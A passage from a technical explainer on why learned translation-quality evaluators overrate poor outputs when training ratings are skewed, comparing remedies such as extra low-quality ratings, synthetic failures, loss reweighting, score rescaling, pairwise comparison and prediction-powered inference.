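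In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges scored answers above the human ratings, LLaMA-3-8B by 23.0 points on average and Qwen2.5-7B by 9.5. These averages cover all the answers and could come from a constant offset, so they don't show whether the judges treat poor answers differently from good ones. The judges' scores also correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than with the human ratings (0.28 and 0.34), which suggests that they share some mistakes, so agreement between two judges is weak evidence that either is right.

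Other studies have found different patterns. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several in which judges avoided both ends of the scale, which would raise the scores of poor answers and lower those of excellent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites one in which language models graded essays more strictly than people did. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, experts gave the answers an average of only 36%, which left plenty of room to overrate them. Four of the five judges were too lenient, but GPT-5.4 scored the answers about one percentage point below the experts.

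## What corrects the bias, and what does each correction cost?

Before correcting an evaluator, a developer has to know roughly how many poor outputs it will score. In the two-level example, where outputs deserve either 20 or 90, training on balanced data instead of data with 10% poor examples takes 30 points off the average score of poor outputs. Whether that lowers the overall error depends on the mix in use:

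| Share of poor outputs in use | Mean squared error, trained on 10% poor | Mean squared error, trained on 50% poor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 367 | 784 |
| 25% | 773 | 784 |
| 50% | 1,451 | 784 |

Balanced training more than doubles the error when poor outputs are rare and nearly halves it when they are common. It breaks even when just over 25% of outputs are poor. Correcting the skew therefore makes sense for screening a weak system's output, but not for scoring the entries to a strong contest. In this example, the balanced evaluator has the same error at every mix of good and poor outputs, so it is the safer choice when the mix is unknown.

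No correction is needed here when only the ranking matters, as when the lowest-scoring tenth of outputs goes to an editor, because both evaluators rank the outputs in the same order.

### Rating more poor translations

The most direct remedy is to have people rate more poor work. Sun and colleagues recommended that datasets include high, medium and low quality by design, for instance by using translation systems of different strengths. Their dataset, MLQE, the source of the Wikipedia ratings described earlier, relies mainly on differences between languages for this variety. It has 10,000 sentences for each of six language pairs. Two pairs have plenty of data for training translation systems (English–German and English–Chinese), two have a moderate amount (Romanian–English and Estonian–English) and two have little (Sinhala–English and Nepali–English).

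*MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) is an expanded version with histograms of the scores. On its newest test set, the average DA score was 36.5 for Nepali–English, 60.1 for Estonian–English and 82.6 for English–German. The low-resource pairs had many low scores. But the German scores were still bunched tightly near the top, even though the team had looked for difficult German and Chinese material by favouring source sentences that shared little vocabulary with the translation systems' training data.

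The whole dataset is therefore much better balanced than its German part. That balance may not help an evaluator score German much more accurately, because a model that can tell languages apart can learn a typical score for each language, as COMET did for contest years. Correcting the German scores reliably requires poor examples in German.

Difficult text can also supply low scores, even for a good translation system. The Russian–English part of the dataset combines Reddit posts with Russian proverbs, all translated by the same system. The Reddit sentences averaged between 74 and 80, depending on the forum, while the proverbs averaged 41. However, an evaluator trained on this data could learn that short, oddly worded sentences get low scores without learning to recognise a bad translation of one.

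The type of rating also affects how many poor examples a dataset contains. One Chinese translation in the dataset says that a caged man enjoys rubbing the rusted "pub", where the English has "bars". Raters gave it a DA score of 33, but an editor had to change only one phrase, so its HTER was 0.33, much better than the Nepali average of 0.66. Across the test sets, the correlation between DA and HTER ranged from −0.76 for Romanian–English to −0.14 for English–Japanese (it is negative because a high HTER is bad). Developers who train on HTER will therefore label some translations with serious errors of meaning as nearly good.

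Collecting such ratings is expensive because three professional translators scored every sentence, giving at least 30,000 scores per language pair. When the scores for a sentence differed by more than 30 points, a new score from another translator replaced the most extreme one. This should remove many careless low scores, which are very damaging where true low scores are rare.

The work also has to be repeated as translation systems improve. For *MTQE.en-he* (2026), three experts rated Google's Hebrew translations of 959 English passages from news, literature, social media and speech. 73% of the translations received an average rating of 70 or more. A new dataset built from one good system is skewed again unless someone adds weaker translations.

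Even a wide spread of scores doesn't cover every kind of mistake. Kocyigit and colleagues pointed out that MLQE's low scores all come from mistakes typical of translation systems.

### Adding artificial failures

Developers can fill some of those gaps without raters, by making translations so bad that the right score is obvious. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *MetricX-24*, did this for seven types of example, using MQM labels from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). They then tested how often the evaluator ranked each artificial translation correctly against the translation or reference it came from. These are the results for their main model when it could see a reference:

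| Type | How they made it | Label | Correct without artificial training data | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Blank text | 25 | 51% | 94% |
| Gibberish | Random words in the right language | 25 | 100% | 100% |
| Fluent but unrelated | A reference for some other sentence | 25 | 81% | 99% |
| Undertranslation | One sentence removed, or 20–80% of the words cut from the end | 5–25 | 69% | 96% |
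| Duplication | The translation twice in a row | 25 | 88% | 94% |
| Missing punctuation | The reference without its final mark | 1 | 84% | 85% |
| Matching the reference | The reference itself | 0 | 76% | 80% |

Without the artificial examples, the model scored a real translation above a blank line only about half the time. Adding more real ratings, DA scores for over 40 other language pairs, raised accuracy on undertranslation from 69% to 82%, but accuracy on blank lines only from 51% to 54%. Real ratings cover translations with something missing, but hardly any blank ones.

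Juraska and colleagues added only one example of each type for every 100 ordinary ones in the first stage of training, and one for every 5,000 in the second. They eventually left out duplication because the model learned to detect it anyway. With six types, the second-stage additions make up about 0.1% of the data and raise the average penalty by less than 0.02 points out of 25. These additions give the model examples of failures missing from the ratings but leave the skew almost unchanged, so an evaluator that overrates plausible mistranslations because good translations are so common will probably still overrate them.

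The test also measures ranking, so a metric succeeds if it scores a blank line even a hundredth of a point below the real translation. The blank line's score can still be far too high, as it was when Knowles and colleagues gave MetricX-24 blank translations.

Ordinary accuracy barely changed. Sentence-level agreement with human rankings moved by less than 0.6 points on all four test sets, though each figure comes from a single training run. But the punctuation examples may have done harm, since the model's success on that type fell from 78% to 69% when it had no reference. Juraska and colleagues suspect the labels, which were assigned as if every reference were perfect. A faulty reference without its full stop therefore still got a penalty of only 1, and artificial labels of this kind can make an evaluator lenient.

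MetricX-25 still uses the artificial examples in both stages, but their labels stop at 25, while MQM penalties for recent, longer documents now have no upper limit. A document with six major errors (30 points) therefore scores worse than an empty translation. Juraska and colleagues consider this acceptable because most of the artificial examples are single sentences.

In *XCOMET*, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) added artificial failures for a similar reason, as MQM data contain very few critical errors. They replaced some translations with random sentences and others with translations of a similar but different source, and in others they repeated a phrase of two to four words up to ten times. They tested the result on more than 3,400 German–English translations, some of which were hallucinations (output with little or no connection to the source). The larger xCOMET model ranked a complete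 hallucination below another translation 96% of the time, compared with 88% for an earlier COMET model. It also scored over 90% of the complete hallucinations below 10 out of 100, which is rare direct evidence about the level of the scores.

However, the larger model did worse than the older COMET on repetitive hallucinations (84% against 88%), even though its training data included artificial examples of them. Guerreiro and colleagues changed both the size of the network and much of its training, so neither result shows what the artificial examples contributed.

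### When artificial errors are not enough

Small errors are harder to correct this way. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) had a system translate each sentence 100 times and used COMET to choose the version most similar to the others. The chosen translations often contained wrong numbers or names. In one, a musician left a band in 1980 instead of 1970. By a manual count, 7.2% of the numbers were wrong with a COMET model trained on DA scores, 16.6% with one trained on MQM, and 4.6% with chrF++, a formula that counts matching strings of characters and words.

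They then changed single details in good translations. The average COMET score fell by 0.037 for a changed number, 0.068 for a changed name and 0.232 for a changed ordinary noun. A wrong year or dose can be at least as serious as a misspelled noun, so COMET penalized wrong numbers much too little.

One explanation was that such errors were too rare in the ratings. To test it, Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 translations with damaged numbers and names to COMET's 640,000 rated examples. They lowered the human scores of the damaged translations by 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 standard deviations and trained a separate model with each penalty. The models' agreement with human rankings of systems changed little, by at most 0.006 on average.

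Only the largest penalty made COMET more sensitive to several kinds of number and name errors than to the same changes in nouns. Even then, replacing one digit with another had too little effect on its scores. When the retrained model chose among 100 English–German translations, the numbers in its choices matched the source better than before (90.2 on a 100-point measure of overlap, up from 89.1), but not as well as those in chrF++'s choices (93.4). Using more artificial data did not help.

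Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the encoder gives different numbers very similar vectors, which later training can't easily separate. If so, the evidence is poor, and changing the mix of training examples can't make up for that.

Later models do better. When Guerreiro and colleagues damaged Chinese–English translations in which xCOMET had found no errors, the larger model missed 2.9% of the changed numbers, 6.9% of the changed names and 0.2% of the changed negations. The typical score fell by about 20 points out of 100 for each type of change. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that training on more bad translations explains the improvement, but the encoder is also far larger, which would fit Amrhein and Sennrich's explanation equally well. A search through 100 candidates is also a harsher test, because it favours translations that the evaluator overrates.

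Artificial errors also differ from real ones. *Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Geng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes two differences. Replacing random words makes a translation less fluent than a real system's output, and errors that GPT-4 generates on request are fluent but unlike the ones good translation systems make. The labels can also be wrong, because a system that judges how serious its own errors are tends to be overconfident in its wording.

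The method uses a translation system to translate a source sentence, but keeps each word of the reference translation to which the system assigns a high enough probability. The result contains the system's natural mistakes within an otherwise correct sentence. A second system, whose training data included the correct translation, grades each changed word by how improbable that word is under its own predictions. A final step extends the marked errors to whole phrases, which is how human annotators tend to mark them.

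Geng and colleagues trained QE models only on artificial data and measured their rank correlation with human scores:

| Source of the artificial errors | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Two translation systems | 0.36 | 0.38 |

With real ratings added, the English–German figures were 0.38, 0.35 and 0.43, so realistic errors matter most when human ratings are lacking. All these figures measure ranking, so they don't show whether the models still overrated poor translations. The method also needs a large collection of human translations, which low-resource languages often lack.

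### Giving rare scores more weight

Without collecting or inventing anything, a developer can make the rare low scores count for more in training. The simplest version multiplies each example's squared error by a weight:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,(\hat{y}_i-y_i)^2,\qquad w_i\propto\frac{1}{p_{\text{train}}(y_i)}$$

In the two-level example, this gives the poor 10% as much total weight as the good 90%, so a model with unlimited data would learn the balanced scores of 34 and 76.

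With limited data, balancing makes the estimates less reliable because the model depends heavily on a few poor translations and on any peculiarities they share. By a standard rule of thumb, a weighted set is worth (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² equally weighted examples. After balancing, 1,000 ratings are therefore worth about 360 if 10% are for poor translations, and only about 78 if 2% are.

**Label distribution smoothing**, which Yang and colleagues designed for continuous scores, makes the weights less extreme. It has four steps:

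1. Divide the scale into narrow ranges and count the training examples in each.
2. Replace each count with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours.
3. Weight each example by the inverse of the smoothed count, or by the inverse of its square root for a gentler correction.
4. Train as usual with these weights.

Suppose there are 40 translations with scores in the 50s, 4 in the 60s and 60 in the 70s. Simple inverse weighting would give each translation in the 60s ten times the weight of one in the 50s, although translations in the neighbouring ranges already supply much of the same information. Smoothing removes most of that difference. If the smoothed count is half the range's own count plus a quarter of each neighbour's, the count for the 60s rises from 4 to 27. A low-scoring range with empty neighbours keeps a small count and so a large weight.

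Yang and colleagues also smooth the network's internal features. For each range of scores, they calculate the average and spread of the features, blend these with the values from neighbouring ranges, and adjust each example's features to match. This addresses the problem in the age photographs, where the features for small children resembled those for 30-year-olds.

Their test of how similar two sentences are in meaning is the closest to translation quality. These are the mean squared errors:

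| Method | All scores | Common | Moderately rare | Rarest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.52 | 0.98 |
| Inverse weights | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.48 | 1.05 |
| Inverse weights with smoothed counts | 0.91 | 0.82 | 1.32 | 0.96 |

Simple weighting made the model worse overall, and even on the rarest scores, which the weighting was meant to help. Smoothing the counts improved the model on every group of scores, though very little on the rarest.

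**Balanced MSE** changes the loss in a different way. Ren and colleagues start from the ratio described earlier, which shows how skewed data change the probability of each score. Instead of weighting examples, they build the skew into the training calculation:

1. The network predicts a score, ŷ, as if every score were equally common. A bell curve around ŷ, with standard deviation σ, gives the probability of each possible human score.
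2. The loss multiplies this curve by the training label distribution and rescales it to add up to one, which gives the probabilities expected in the skewed data.
3. Training adjusts the network to make the actual human scores as probable as possible under the skewed curve.
4. After training, the evaluator skips the second step and reports ŷ.

Written as a formula, with 𝒩 for the bell curve, the loss is

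$$L=-\log \mathcal{N}(y;\hat{y},\sigma^2)+\log\int \mathcal{N}(y';\hat{y},\sigma^2)\,p_{\text{train}}(y')\,dy'$$

For a fixed σ, the first term is ordinary squared error apart from constants. The second term is large when ŷ lies among the common scores, so it pushes uncertain predictions away from them. If all scores are equally common, the second term is constant and the method reduces to ordinary training.

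A simpler version replaces the label distribution with the scores in the current batch, the small set of examples that the network processes at one time:

$$L=-\log\frac{\exp\!\left(-(\hat{y}-y)^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\!\left(-(\hat{y}-y_j)^2/2\sigma^2\right)}$$

The loss is low when the prediction is much closer to the example's own score than to the other scores in the batch. The network can learn σ along with its other parameters, so this version needs no histogram.

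On the artificial data with a straight-line relation, weighting by the true label distribution reduced the error from 18.6 to 4.7 under strong skew and from 6.0 to 0.13 under mild skew. Ren and colleagues found that Balanced MSE stayed accurate at every level of skew. Real photographs were less forgiving. The table shows average errors in years when networks estimated people's ages. All columns but the last give equal weight to equally wide age ranges:

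| Method | Common ages | Less common | Rare | All ages | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 7.3 | 15.9 | 32.8 | 13.9 | 8.1 |
| Final layer retrained with smoothed weights | 7.3 | 14.1 | 30.3 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Balanced MSE | 7.7 | 12.7 | 28.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 |

Balanced MSE cut the error for rare ages by 4.6 years and raised it for common ages by 0.3. The ordinary average hardly changed, so anyone who reported only that figure would have seen no benefit. The error for rare ages was still 28 years, probably because a network can't learn what very old or very young faces look like from a few photographs. The drawback was clearer when networks estimated distances in photographs of rooms. The typical error fell from 2.12 to 1.70 metres for rare distances but rose from 0.59 to 0.69 metres for common ones.

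Neither study tested quality estimation, and translation ratings pose two problems that ages and distances mostly don't. The first is rater error. In the earlier example, 1% of good outputs got a 20 by mistake, so about 10 of the 30 lowest ratings were wrong. Giving those 30 ratings half of the total weight would raise the mistaken ratings' share of it from 1% to about 17%, and the evaluator would learn to underrate some good outputs. Having a second person rate the lowest-scoring examples before giving them extra weight would reduce this risk with little extra work, because there are so few.

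The second problem is that low scores are concentrated in certain languages, so developers would need separate weights for each language pair. A pair like English–German would then have very few poor examples to weight.

### Rescaling the scores afterwards

An evaluator that is already in use can be corrected without changing the evaluator itself, by using a curve to convert its scores. Isotonic regression, the method that von Däniken and colleagues used, fits this curve to a sample of human ratings. It sorts the sample by predicted score. Wherever the average human rating falls as the predicted score rises, it merges neighbouring predictions and assigns them their average human rating, repeating this until the curve never falls.

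If half the outputs in the two-level example are poor, such a curve converts the skewed evaluator's scores into the balanced evaluator's. This lowers the mean squared error from 1,451 to 784 without retraining, but the developer needs a new curve when the share of poor outputs changes.

Retraining can correct more than a conversion curve can when an evaluator gives the same score for different reasons. Suppose one translation scores 80 because it clearly has a few small flaws, and another scores 80 because it is probably worth 90 but has a one-in-seven chance of being nonsense worth 20. If nonsense becomes nine times as common relative to good work, the second translation should drop to 48, while the first should stay at 80. A conversion curve receives only the number 80, so it has to give both translations the same new score, whereas a model retrained on the new mix can score them differently.

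In *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, Salvin and Hingmire (2026) show the same limit with real data. They took translations from English into five Indian languages, with 1,400 human-rated segments per language, and rewrote them in the Latin alphabet. The wording stayed the same, so they kept the original human ratings. COMET's score for one flawless Malayalam translation fell from 94.4 to 56.2. The average score fell by 15.1 points for Gujarati but rose by 1.0 for Marathi.

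The rewriting caused two separate faults. Scores for different languages moved by different amounts, and COMET also became worse at ranking the translations within each language. Salvin and Hingmire fitted several corrections on half of the data and tested them on the other half:

| Correction | Average shift from the original script | Rank correlation within each language | Rank correlation across languages |
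|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 0.310 | 0.160 |
| Add a constant for each language | 0.6 | 0.310 | 0.280 |
| Quantile mapping | 0.6 | 0.310 | 0.298 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.7 | 0.309 | 0.282 |
| *Original script, for comparison* | 0 | 0.564 | 0.488 |

Every correction nearly removed the first fault, but none fixed the second, because each kept the scores within a language in the same order. (Isotonic regression can create ties, which explains its 0.309.) To improve the ranking, Salvin and Hingmire had to use other information, such as how many pieces the encoder splits each word into. A model given this information recovered an average of 17% of the lost correlation in languages it had not trained on, but it made the results for Marathi worse.

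When ratings are skewed, rescaling can lower scores that are too high across a whole range, but it can't help an evaluator detect a missing "not".

Quantile mapping, the other method in the table, needs no human ratings. It ranks the *n* scores in a group and replaces each one with the score at the same position in a reference distribution:

$$s'_i = Q_R\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{rank}(s_i)}{n+1}\right)$$

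*Q<sub>R</sub>* gives the reference score below which a given share of the reference scores fall. Salvin and Hingmire recommend a few hundred segments per group and warn that the groups must be equally good. If one group really is worse, the method removes that difference along with the distortion. In the invented test, the evaluator gave the strong and weak systems average scores of 84 and 68. Applying the method to them separately would give both the same average.

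A developer could instead adjust an evaluator's scores as a set so that their distribution matches that of human scores. This would spread the scores over more of the scale without adding any information about the translations, and the scores would become less accurate on average. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 20, a calibrated evaluator's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with them, and both follow bell curves. After the adjustment, the evaluator would overrate translations that humans score 40 points below the mean by an average of 20 points instead of 30, but its mean squared error across all translations would rise from 300 to 400.

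### Comparing translations in pairs

Evaluators avoid part of the problem when they learn from pairs of translations of the same source, as chatbot reward models learn from pairs of answers. Anything that shifts both scores equally, such as an easy source sentence, cancels out.

In the two-level example, the share of poor outputs cancels too. Take a pair in which one translation is good and the other poor, and only one of them has the warning sign. The odds that the one with the sign is the poor one are

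$$\frac{0.8\times 0.8}{0.2\times 0.2}=16$$

That is a 94% probability, whether poor outputs make up half of the training data or 2% of it. This result depends on training the model on choices between two outputs. A model trained on randomly drawn pairs to predict the difference in scores still shrinks that difference. If the quality of one translation in a pair is independent of the other's, such a model predicts a difference of 42 points for this pair after balanced training, but only 20 after training on 10% poor examples.

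Skew still makes the ratings less efficient. When 10% of translations are poor, only 18% of random pairs contain one good and one poor, and at 2% only 4% do. People would spend most of their time choosing between two good translations. Comparisons are also slow for an evaluator that has to read both translations together, since covering every pair of 20 candidates takes 190 comparisons instead of 20 scores. And a preference gives no absolute level, so a company can't use it to decide whether the better of two translations is good enough to publish.

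### Correcting an average with a few human ratings

Measuring a whole system may not require correcting individual scores. Prediction-powered inference, the method of Gao and colleagues described earlier, uses a small random sample of human ratings to correct the evaluator's average. However lenient the evaluator is, the corrected average matches the one human raters would give, apart from sampling error.

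However, an evaluator that can barely separate good translations from bad saves little human work, so the saving is smallest where narrowly spread ratings have already weakened the evaluator. The saving is roughly the squared correlation. If the correlations for the Wikipedia data held within each system's output, it would be about 7% for English–German and 58% for Romanian–English. A margin of error that takes 62 human ratings without an evaluator would then take about 57 for English–German and 26 for Romanian–English.

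The correction changes only the average, so a poor translation that scored 68 keeps that score and still passes a cutoff of 60. Each new system also needs its own sample, because an evaluator can underrate one system and overrate another, as xCOMET did in the Chinese–English data from 2023.
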